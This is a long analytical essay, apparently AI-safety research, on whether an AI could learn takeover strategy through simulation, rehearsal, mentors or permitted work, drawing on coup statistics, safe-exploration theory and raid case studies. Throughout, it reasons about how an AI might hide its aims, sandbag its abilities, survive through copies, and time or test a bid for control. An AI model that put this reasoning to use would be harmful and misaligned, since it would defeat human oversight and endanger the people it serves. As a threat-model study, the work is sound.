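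The assumption about heaven is needed because an agent that already received nearly the highest reward would lose almost nothing by never pressing the button. Three well-known designs for asymptotically optimal agents would still press it, because they keep trying everything whether or not a heaven exists.

According to the theorem, an agent cannot both be sure of finding the best action in every possible world and expect to survive in a dangerous one. A sensible agent would give up being sure, so the theorem does not imply that a clever AI will destroy itself by experimenting. It also does not establish how long the agent lasts, and an AI that needed to win only once would not have to survive every danger forever.

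Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that eventually stops exploring. A safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is an even chance that the date never comes. The agent discounts each step by a tenth. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.59 on average, against 0.50 for playing safe, so the agent tries it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward has dropped to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again, and would not find out if the reward began at step 200.

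One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. An AI planning a takeover would presumably also find some methods too dangerous to try. It would have to judge those methods by its prior beliefs, and it might reject some that would have worked.

### Asking a mentor

One way to avoid a trap is to ask someone who knows where it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and it does this more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must avoid the trap.

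Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. At each step the learner either acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is a much harsher measure than their average. A learner that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of reaching the end without catastrophe.

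Their negative result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. Their positive result requires two conditions. First, the mentor's way of acting must be simple enough to learn in a world without catastrophes. Second, advice must carry over between similar situations, so that when the learner follows advice given for another situation, its extra risk is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two. Under these conditions, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero as the period gets longer. Later work by Plaut and colleagues extends this to a learner whose objective also includes high reward, in a world with traps, no resets and infinitely many states.

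The proofs show that safe learning is possible in principle, but it may be extremely slow. In the 2025 version, the limit on average regret shrinks more slowly the more features it takes to describe a situation. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. Describing a political crisis takes far more than ten. A real learner might do much better than the worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

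Almost anyone could mentor an AI that was hiding its aims, as long as the skills were ordinary. A system that advises a company on negotiations can ask an experienced negotiator what she would do, and nobody will find the question odd. But asking how to overpower people gives away the aim, so the mentor becomes a source of exposure. People also give good advice on avoiding what they regard as catastrophes, but these might not include an AI's deletion.

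The AI could instead consult written sources, which don't record who reads them. But a book can't answer questions about a case its author never considered, and the safety proofs need a mentor who will answer questions about the current situation. A copy of the AI would keep the secret but know no more than the AI does. Human accomplices who wanted power for themselves might act as mentors until their aims diverged from the AI's. No expert could advise the AI on the last step, because nobody has ever taken over the world.

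### What waiting is worth

An actor with nobody to ask can still put off an irreversible act until it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, worked out the value of waiting when deciding whether to build on wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still flood it next year, but it can't undo the flooding if people turn out to have valued the place. The value of the information it gains by waiting is called the quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

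Suppose a colonel is considering a coup. He values success at 100, failure at −100 and doing nothing at 0. Success depends entirely on whether the capital's garrison joins him, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will. If he acts this year, his expected gain is 60 − 40 = 20.

Suppose instead that he waits a year, by which time he will know what the garrison would do, and that he counts gains next year at 90% of their value. He acts only if the garrison is on his side, so his expected gain is 0.9 × 60 = 54. If he waited and learned nothing, he would face the same gamble a year late, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The quasi-option value is the difference between 54 and 18, or 36. Delay alone lowers his expected gain by 2, so waiting leaves him 34 better off than acting now.

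He doesn't need perfect information. A rumour that is right 80% of the time raises the value of waiting to 36, which is still more than 20. He breaks even with a source that is right about 62% of the time. Below that, he should act now or not at all, because the information is too unreliable to justify the delay.

Waiting has this value only if it teaches him something. If he can find out what the garrison will do only by starting the coup, another year gains him nothing, and he should act now if he is ever going to. This makes it hard to believe both that an AI can learn strategy only through open trial and that it would wait patiently for the right moment. Waiting helps if the AI can learn in the meantime by watching, reading or doing other work, or if it is gaining strength. The calculation also leaves out the chance that someone replaces the actor while it waits.

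### How final a failed coup is

Coups seem to be the clearest case of a political gamble that nobody gets to repeat. The political scientists Powell and Thyne introduced the standard dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have kept it up to date. They count open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting leader, and classify an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The dataset contains 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) also gives a total of more than 490.

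These totals may soon change. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added that day's coup attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions were coming. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), soldiers in Niamey, the capital, fought for several hours against forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had himself come to power in 2023. The government kept control.

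The success rate of one half covers only coups that were attempted, so it probably overstates the chance that a randomly chosen plot would succeed. Attempts occur in only about 4% of the years in which a country could have had one, so plotters probably wait for good odds, and many plots are never carried out. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate count that runs from 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the coups they carried out, or 41% if the conspiracies count as failures. Neither figure includes plots that were dropped in secret, which nobody can count.

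*Bolsonaro joins a rogues' gallery of coup plotters held to account*, by the political scientists Chin and Wright, reports that most leaders of failed coups survive them, and that by one estimate 40% of conspirators get off fairly lightly, with demotion or dismissal, for example. *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025) cites an estimate that slightly over 60% of conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 were imprisoned or executed. Both figures probably come from the same estimate, with the first counting the conspirators who were punished lightly and the second counting the rest.

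If half of all attempts fail and 60% of the losers end up in prison or dead, each attempt carries about a 30% chance of prison or death. A plotter who makes two attempts has a 49% chance of avoiding both outcomes. Prison can be reversible, though, since some people have recovered from the loss of position it brings.

| Plotter | Failed attempt | What followed | How he later won power |
|---|---|---|---|
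| Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, France | Strasbourg, 1836; Boulogne, 1840 | Exile to America; then a life sentence, from which he escaped in 1846 | Won the presidential election of 1848 and made himself emperor after a coup in 1851 |
| Adolf Hitler, Germany | Munich, 1923 | A five-year sentence, of which he served less than nine months | Became chancellor in 1933 |
| Jerry Rawlings, Ghana | May 1979 | Arrest, until mutinous soldiers freed him | Seized power in June 1979 and again in 1981 |
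| Hugo Chávez, Venezuela | February 1992 | Two years in prison | Won the presidential election of 1998 |

Stokes (2023) holds Chávez responsible for two failed coups in 1992, although he was already in prison when other officers launched the second.

All four survived because their opponents did not kill them immediately. The French government put Louis-Napoléon on a ship in 1836 without trying him. The judges in Munich sympathised with Hitler and declined to deport him to his native Austria. A new Venezuelan president dropped the case against Chávez.

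Hitler's and Chávez's followers mattered as much as their judges. De Bruin and Sullivan point out that an officer expelled from the army loses the weapons and troops he would need for another coup, while a politician's popular support usually survives his fall. Chávez lost his troops but gained popular support. The government let him appear on television to tell his men to surrender, and he became famous for saying that they had failed "for now". Hitler used his trial in the same way. Both then sought power through elections, so they seem to have learned something about method from their failures. Although everyone knew what they had tried to do, this exposure did them little harm, because many voters either shared their aims or did not mind them.

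These men are famous partly because they are unusual. Chin and Wright count thousands of plotters whom governments have brought to justice and write that only "a few" failed leaders later came to power. Ferdinand Marcos, the ousted president of the Philippines, organised coup plots from exile and never returned to office. Chin and Wright also think that leaders who escape punishment are more likely to come back. In February 2020 Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, brought armed soldiers into the legislature and threatened to dissolve it, then backed down and suffered no consequences. His party won a supermajority the next year.

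Leniency toward failed plotters can last for generations. *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice* reports that Brazil had never punished a coup attempt of any kind before September 2025, when its Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of plotting one. Failure is therefore dangerous for a human plotter but not reliably final, and how final it is depends largely on the people who defeated him.

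### Second chances for an AI

Louis-Napoléon still wanted the throne when he left prison. An AI's developer, unlike a court, can try to change what the AI wants by retraining it, and can test the result by running the model thousands of times. If the retraining works, the AI will not make a second attempt, even if people are lenient. But if the model only learns to behave well while people are watching, retraining is closer to a short prison sentence, after which it may try again.

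Developers also have reasons to be lenient. A model may have cost a great deal to train, and customers may depend on it, so repairing it and returning it to service will often look better than scrapping it. Popularity can also protect a model. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after many of them complained. GPT-4o had not attacked anyone, however, and fewer customers might have wanted it back if it had.

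Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports locking a model's weights away, as OpenAI did, rather than deleting them. Deletion is irreversible, and the weights are evidence while investigators still disagree about what the model was trying to do. Keeping them preserves the developer's chance to learn more but leaves some risk that somebody will run the model again.

Copies could also make failure less final. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to keep running elsewhere after the original stopped, and that on some views of identity the agent would then not have been destroyed. The protection depends on whether the copies fail separately. Suppose ten copies each make 14 trials, with a 5% chance of ruin each time. If each copy's ruin affects only itself, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9%. If the first failure leads the developer to shut down all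 ten, they survive only if none of the 140 trials ends in ruin, and the chance of that is less than 0.1%.

Copies on one developer's computers would probably fail together, while copies of an open model on strangers' machines could fail one at a time.

Hitler remembered what had gone wrong in Munich, but a surviving copy of a model, restarted from its original weights, would have no memory of what another copy did. To learn from that copy's failure, it would need the copy's records or someone else's account. The investigators of the 2026 incidents have published several detailed accounts of this kind.

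## Substitutes for open trial: simulation, rehearsal and permitted work

A planner that cannot risk a failed attempt may still be able to practise in other ways. The prime minister who was considering an ultimatum to her coalition partner could ask a computer to predict his answer, or rehearse the conversation with an adviser who knows him. She could also draw on twenty years of bargaining in lesser posts, where her party and the taxpayers bore the consequences of her mistakes. An AI could likewise use simulation, rehearsal and permitted work, which means tasks in strategy, politics, business or war that people knowingly give it. If any of these can teach what an open trial would teach, the argument that an AI could not practise fails.

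### Imitating people with language models

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. Researchers simulate a person by describing her to the model and telling it to answer a question as she would. They simulate a state by describing its weapons, leader and quarrel with a neighbour, and having the model choose from a list of moves. Several copies of the model can play advisers or rival governments and respond to one another.

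In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in this way. They have since updated the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and played five games for real money. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Participants repeated the survey and games two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice. The model had to predict answers it had not seen.

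| What the prediction used | Survey answers right | Average error in the money games (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group's commonest answer, or its average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Age, gender, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

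The interview helped a good deal with opinions but not at all with the games, which are closer to strategy because a player's earnings depend on someone else's choice. The simulated players behaved too much like people who care only about their earnings.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results when they asked new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built simulations of people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave both the people and the simulations 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's averaged about 0.20. The simulations scored 74.8% on the paper's measure of accuracy, compared with 73.4% for a model given no information about the person. Their estimates of the whole group's average answer were about as far off as a poll of ten people would be.

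Peng and colleagues also explain the 85% figure that made the 2024 version of Park's study well known. It is the simulation's accuracy divided by how consistently the people repeated their own answers. On that scale, the best result in the table above is 92%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%.

A head of government has far more words on record than a survey volunteer does, so a model might imitate her better. But most of those words come from speeches, which may be a poor guide to what she does in private when a partner threatens to walk out.

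### Predicting what an action will change

A strategist needs to know what effect her action would have, and a model can describe people well without being able to predict that effect. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested this on two field experiments to increase Covid vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Official records showed who had been vaccinated. In the Swedish data that the researchers held out for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points.

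The researchers trained four models on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys. The models estimated the payment's effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The researchers then trained them on a fifth of the trial's own participants instead. The models predicted the vaccination rates well, but they put the payment's effect between 1.6 and 2.8 points because it happened to be 1.6 in that fifth of the sample. Across all eight effects in the two trials, the models' errors were no easier to distinguish from chance than the errors from predicting no effect every time.

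This was a hard test because the real effects were mostly small and the trials noisy. Simulations did better in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used three published experiments on foreign-policy judgement. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. Some of the original participants had decided alone, some had discussed the question as equals, and some had advised a leader. When GPT-4o played the participants, the simulated effects went in the same direction as the human ones in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons between groups.

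That is moderate evidence at best. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, and the original results, published in 2022, may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Zhu and colleagues also found that the simulated size of an effect was less reliable than its direction. Similarly, in five experiments, Park's simulations ranked the effects nearly correctly but typically made them about five times too large.

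Someone choosing between two slogans may only need to know which one works better, but the colonel planning a coup also needs to know how large the effect will be. If he has to keep two thirds of the garrison in its barracks, learning that a broadcast would make soldiers somewhat more likely to stay there does not help him much.

### Crisis games between models

Models can also play against each other, as chess programs do. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced its intended move, and then privately chose its actual move without seeing the rival's choice. The moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the moves,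 not the scores.

In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other two models. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its own, because it kept holding back and its rivals learned that they could pressure it. In games with a fixed last turn, GPT-5.2 won six of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign at the end. Gemini had just forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened.

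Gemini's account of its opponent's habits was accurate for an earlier stage of the game but no longer held. This is a serious problem for learning strategy by observation, because a government's behaviour in many ordinary disputes may be a poor guide to how it will act once it believes it is about to lose control permanently.

These games are also a better guide to models than to human leaders. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, rates Payne calls remarkably high by historical standards. He also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same imagined crisis between the United States and China, and hardly changed their play to suit the opponent's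 character. An AI that had practised only against these models would never have met an opponent who backed down, as Khrushchev did when he removed his missiles from Cuba in 1962.

The great advantage of simulated play is its speed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game called Intelligence Rising, in which people play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. The organisers ran 43 games in nearly four years. At that pace, it would take about 70 years to run the 780 trials needed to tell a method that wins 50% of its contests from one that wins 60%. AI models could probably play that many games in days.

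Running more games reduces noise but doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes. Suppose threats work on 50% of real ministers and offers on 60%, but simulated ministers give in to threats too easily, so threats work on 70% of them. After 780 simulated games, the planner would be almost certain, wrongly, that threats work better than offers.

### How a planner exploits a flawed simulator

A simulator's errors do more harm to a planner that searches for the best plan than to one that tests a plan it already has. Suppose every plan would work 20% of the time. The simulator rates most of them correctly, but a flaw makes it rate one plan in a hundred as nearly certain to succeed. A planner that looks at ten plans has about a 10% chance of finding one of these. The chance rises to 63% if it looks at 100 plans, and finding one is practically certain if it looks at 1,000. A planner that finds one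 will choose it because no correctly rated plan scores as high, but the plan would still work only 20% of the time.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner to move a cube with a robot arm by having it practise inside a learned model of the arm and the cube. In that model, a grasp that missed the cube could still attach it to the arm, so the planner produced grasps that missed. Better search could not have fixed this, so the researchers had to run the planner in the task itself, record its failures, use them to correct the model and train the planner again. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this model, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

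Simulated people have flaws of the same kind. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks that developers normally run with simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the AI agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real customers, the best of 31 simulators scored 76, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers, which casts some doubt on the idea that a very intelligent AI could simply imagine its opponents accurately.

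An agent can learn to exploit simulated users. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little scored higher than one trained with a less predictable simulated user. The paper concludes that the first agent had found phrases that suited that simulator, while its real competence got worse. An AI that practised persuasion on simulated ministers might likewise learn what works on the simulation without getting better at persuading real ministers.

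*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a general form. Write J for the value of a plan, meaning the total reward it can expect. A simulator is exploitable if there are two plans, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) in the simulator, but J(π′) > J(π) in reality.

If the planner may choose any plan, including plans that change over time, then every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all plans exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. The proof does not show how serious the resulting mistake would be. The two plans ranked in the wrong order might differ by a trivial amount, or the planner might never consider either of them.

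The same work proves that a planner can avoid errors above a chosen size by looking only a limited number of steps ahead, because small mistakes then have less time to build up. For example, a simulator that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten steps of a short plan right 60% of the time, but all fifty steps of a long one only 8% of the time. This favours an AI that can plan a few steps, observe the result and plan again over one that must commit to a long plan in advance.

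A careful planner could check its preferred plans on a second simulator. In the example with 1,000 plans, if the two simulators' flaws were independent, only one plan in 10,000 would falsely appear to work in both, and the chance that the 1,000 included such a plan would fall to about 10%. But two language models trained on much the same text probably share many flaws. To find the shared flaws, the planner needs outside data, as the robot's designers did, and getting that data for a takeover seems to require the real-world trials the planner was trying to avoid.

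### McRaven's theory and the raid on Son Tay

Soldiers who can use a plan only once can also practise it on a copy of the target. In a 1993 thesis, the American naval officer William McRaven, who later commanded the unit that killed Osama bin Laden, made repeated practice part of a general theory. According to CNA (2020), an American research organisation, the thesis has drawn some criticism and inspired other writers to produce their own theories.

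In *Spec Ops*, McRaven argues that a small force needs "relative superiority" to defeat a larger one in a strong defensive position. This is a decisive advantage at the pivotal moment of the fight, which the small force must then keep until the mission is over. In 1940, a force of 69 German commandos attacked the Belgian fort of Eben Emael, which had a garrison of 650. They arrived by glider with special explosive charges and gained the advantage within five minutes, although the Belgians fought on for another day. McRaven attributes such successes to six principles, which are simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose. Risk is often greatest just before the pivotal moment, because defences get stronger as the attackers get closer, so a force that moves quickly spends less time in danger.

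He built the theory from only eight famous operations, all of which had almost unlimited resources and the best intelligence their governments could supply. Such a sample can show how well-prepared raids succeed but not how often they fail.

One of the eight, which McRaven considers the best modern example of a successful operation, was an attempt to free American prisoners from a camp at Son Tay, 23 miles from Hanoi. In May 1970 intelligence analysts learned that 55 to 80 Americans, depending on the account, were there. The raiders trained in Florida on a full-size copy of the camp, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* describes as wooden posts with cloth stretched between them for walls. The CIA also built a table-top model that planners could study under different phases of the moon. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, the force rehearsed the mission 170 times and flew 790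 hours, while very few of its members knew the target. Many of the helicopter crews thought they were going to Cuba.

The raiders went in on the night of 20 November with 56 soldiers on the ground and more than 100 aircraft in support, while the Navy dropped flares over Haiphong harbour to simulate an attack there. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rescue Attempt* reports that one helicopter fired on the guard towers and another crash-landed inside the camp on purpose, to save time. Another group landed by mistake at a similar compound nearby and got into a firefight. The raiders had often practised what to do if part of the force was missing, so the others took over that group's tasks at once. The raid lasted 27 minutes. One man broke an ankle and another had a minor wound. A missile hit a supporting fighter, but helicopters rescued its crew.

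The raiders had spent months rehearsing an attack on a camp that held no prisoners. The North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners in July, according to *Son Tay* (2018), an account by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. Barnett (2015) points out in *The Son Tay Raid, need for special operations forces* that the move came at about the time the American chiefs of staff approved the plan.

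### What a rehearsal leaves out

The practice in Florida taught the raiders how to carry out their own movements and how to recover from their own accidents. It could not tell them whether the cells had anyone in them, since the copy was only as accurate as the information that went into it. Nor could it tell them what the enemy would do next. North Vietnam responded by gathering its prisoners into fewer places, which made another raid harder. (It also made life better for the prisoners, who could now talk to each other and knew that someone had come for them.)

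American forces still prepare this way. After they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that they had rehearsed for months, used a replica of the house, and studied his meals, clothes and pets. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aim was "not to get it right, but to ensure we cannot get it wrong." However, the people defending a replica are the attackers' colleagues. They can make the rehearsal difficult, but they have to guess what the real guards would do, and they don't expect to die.

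In politics, much more of the plan depends on other people's reactions. The colonel can time the drive to the radio station and have his officers practise the broadcast, but he can't rehearse the garrison's decision. Suppose his own men must carry out ten parts of the plan, all of which must succeed, and there is then a 60% chance that the garrison joins him. If practice raises the reliability of each part from 90% to 99%, his chance of success rises from 21% to 54%, but no amount of practice can raise it above 60%.

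Rehearsal would therefore suit an AI best where its plan depends on machines, which behave much the same in an exercise as in a real operation. Practising on copies of software would also take few resources compared with 790 hours of flying. But the Pentagon owned the base in Florida and controlled who entered it, whereas an AI mostly runs on computers that belong to its developer or a customer. The people it was practising against might therefore own the computers it rehearsed on and have a right to inspect the records.

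### Learning strategy at work

People already use AI systems to help choose military targets, plan election campaigns, prepare negotiations and run businesses. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies around the world are exploring how AI could help with crisis decisions and contingency planning. An AI with such a job acts in the real world, against real opponents, at someone else's expense. Its users will usually attribute a poor result to incompetence and see a good one as a reason to give it more work. The system need not have any hostile purpose while it learns. It could learn to bargain well through years of honest work, and would still have that skill if its goals later turned out to be bad.

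The AI-run shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco is a small example of permitted work. If it fails, the company will lose its investment, but no one will conclude that the AI manager was trying to seize power.

Park's AI interviewer also did permitted work, arranged by the researchers, and its interviews show how much people will tell a machine. Its 1,052 conversations came to nearly seven million words about childhoods, families, arrests and politics. The researchers paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Peng and colleagues report that a startup that grew out of the 2024 study raised $100 million to build simulations of people.

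Working in the world is useful practice only if the results get back to the system that did the work. A model does not automatically change when it finishes a task. A negotiator may ask for advice on Monday, close the deal on Friday and never mention it again. Results can return in several ways:

- Through training, when a developer uses records of past work to adjust a model's weights. This puts the lesson into every copy of the new version.
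- Through memory, when a system keeps notes and reads them before its next task. The notes usually stay with one customer, and other copies never see them.
- Through logs, when a company stores a record of what happened. They teach a model nothing until somebody trains it on them or lets it read them.

There is good evidence that models can learn such lessons through training. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on interviews, surveys and answers from other participants, its accuracy on the national survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. Memory can also help. Payne's models used their records of a rival's earlier moves to forecast the next one, sometimes very well. Anthropic's office shop improved too, but by then the model that had made the mistakes was no longer running it.

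A language model needs an enormous amount of text to learn a language, but once it has learned a great deal, it needs much less data to adapt to a new task. A company might therefore be able to collect enough results to train a model on business plans, even if each plan takes three months to yield a single result. In Batistoni's Swedish trial, about 1,650 participants were enough to teach models the vaccination rates, though not the effect of paying people.

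Having many customers also makes it easier to separate a method's effect from chance. A system that advises on 10,000 negotiations a year and learns how 8% of them ended would have 800 results. That is enough to distinguish a method that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, which would take the strategist with four contests a year about 195 years. This works only if customers are assigned advice at random. If the system recommends ultimatums only against opponents who already look weak, ultimatums will seem more effective than they are. Companies often run randomised tests of their products, so they might well do the randomising themselves.

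An employer can see from permitted work how capable the system is, and may also see its methods, since the employer owns the records. If an AI adviser won nearly every negotiation, people would have good reason to be careful with it, even if they didn't doubt its loyalty. It might hide its abilities by underperforming, but then it would get less practice with its best methods and might lose the job to a better model.

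The greater weakness is that nobody will commission the last step. A campaign adviser finds out how voters respond to a party's promises while courts, police and parliament go on as usual. It doesn't find out how an army behaves when an AI stops obeying orders. Military work comes closer, because the opponents are armed and fighting back, but there the AI has a government behind it, with that government's soldiers, money and legal authority. (Such jobs can also bring an AI power as well as skill, which is a separate danger.)

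### Which obstacles the substitutes remove

| Substitute | Cost | Exposure | Final loss | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Mostly removed, since computing is cheap | Removed as far as the opponent is concerned, though the owner of the computers may see it | Removed | A reliable answer about how real people would change their behaviour |
| Rehearsal | Reduced, but a good copy can be expensive | Reduced if the opponent does not see it or recognise it | Mostly removed | The opponent's reaction |
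| Permitted work | Removed, because people pay | Intentions stay hidden, abilities and methods do not | Mostly removed, though a model that does badly may lose its place | Practice in acting against the people it works for |

The substitutes are stronger together than they appear in the table. Results from permitted work could correct a simulator, much as the robot's failures did, and the AI could use the improved simulator to choose what to rehearse. For ordinary politics and business, this combination might replace open trial almost completely, so the claim that an AI could not practise strategy at all is probably false. The claim is more convincing for one skill, predicting what people will do once they realise that an AI is trying to take control from them, because neither customers nor old records can provide examples of that.

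People can't observe that situation either, but they can rehearse for it. Players in Intelligence Rising practise responding to stolen models, broken agreements and sudden jumps in what AI can do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments in the game usually reacted late and slowly. If such exercises taught real officials to react faster, governments' past behaviour would be a less reliable guide for an AI planning against them.

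## How reliable an untested plan can be

An AI would still have to guess how people would respond to an open bid for control, however much it had practised in private or at work. The bid would be a one-shot plan, meaning that nobody has tried its decisive part as a whole or can repeat it after a failure. People carry out such plans fairly often, and many of the plans work. For example, about half of attempted coups succeed, though most of the officers who lead them have probably never led one before.

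### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must work, and each works 90% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole plan works 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. For the whole plan to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 99% of the time.

That calculation treats every failure as final. If the planner can repair half the failures as they happen, for example by sending a second driver when the first gets lost, each step in effect works 95% of the time and the plan works 60% of the time.

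| Steps, each 90% reliable | No repairs | Half of failures repaired | Four fifths repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 67% |

The number of steps in a plan depends partly on how you describe it. Seizing a radio station is one step, or six if you count tasks such as finding the engineer who knows how to switch on the transmitter. Dividing a plan into many small steps can make it look hopeless if you forget that smaller steps are also easier. A good planner also looks for plans with few steps, so a critic who invents a long plan for an AI may be refuting one it would never use.

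The assumption of independence matters more. In a coup, one cause can affect every step. Suppose that in four cases out of five the soldiers are fed up with the government, and each step then works 99% of the time. In the fifth they are loyal, and each step works only 54% of the time. Each step still works 90% of the time overall, but the plan now works 72% of the time instead of 35%, because the failures mostly happen together. A plotter who has got through nine steps has good reason to think the soldiers are on his side and the tenth will work too.

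But repairs and backups help less when failures share a cause. If this plotter can repair half of his failures, his chance rises only from 72% to 78%, because too much fails for him to repair when the whole garrison is against him. Three independent plans, each with a 50% chance of working, would give him an 87.5% chance that at least one works, but if all three depend on the same mistaken belief about the army, they are no better than one. An AI's mistakes about people would probably share a cause too, like the flaws of two simulators trained on the same text, so its plan might go almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

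### When a rehearsal is worth the risk

A planner can improve these odds by trying the plan, or part of it, beforehand. Let p₀ be the chance that the plan works untested and p₁ the chance that it works after a trial. The trial itself has a chance d of ending the project, perhaps because people discover it and shut the planner down. A planner that holds the trial survives it with probability 1 − d and then succeeds with probability p₁, so the trial is worthwhile only if

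(1 − d)p₁ > p₀, or in other words d < 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁

| Chance of success untested | Chance after a trial | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 99% | 4% |

Since p₁ cannot be more than 100%, a planner that already has a 95% chance of success should never accept a risk above 5%, even for a trial that would make success certain. A planner with a 10% chance has much less to lose. Other things being equal, the more capable a planner is, the less reason it has to practise openly, so the trials people see should come mostly from weak planners.

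Other things may not be equal, because a capable planner may also be better at designing safe trials, which lowers d, or may learn more from each one, which raises p₁. It might then rehearse a great deal, in ways that people are less likely to notice. McRaven's raiders had excellent resources and still rehearsed constantly, because rehearsing on friendly ground carried little risk of ending the mission.

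The rule also determines when to stop testing. Suppose successive trials would raise a plan's chance of success from 30% to 50%, then to 65%, then to 75%, and each carries a 20% risk of ending the project. A trial is worth that risk only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.25. The first two do and the third does not, so the planner should act after two trials, even though the plan still has a 35% chance of failing. Including the risk of the trials, the project's overall chance of success is 42%, compared with 30% without any trials. A sensible planner may therefore act on a plan it knows to be poor because further trials are too dangerous.

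We have assumed so far that the planner goes ahead whatever the trial shows. But a trial can also reveal that the plan is hopeless, which is useful if the planner would be fairly content to stay as it is. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of being sound and is otherwise certain to fail, and a trial reveals whether it is sound. The planner assigns a value of 1 to success, 0.5 to staying as it is, and 0 to destruction. Acting at once is worth 0.8. Holding the trial and then acting only if the plan is sound is worth (1 − d) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), where d is the risk that the trial destroys the planner. The trial is therefore worthwhile if d is below about 11%, even though it does nothing to improve the plan.

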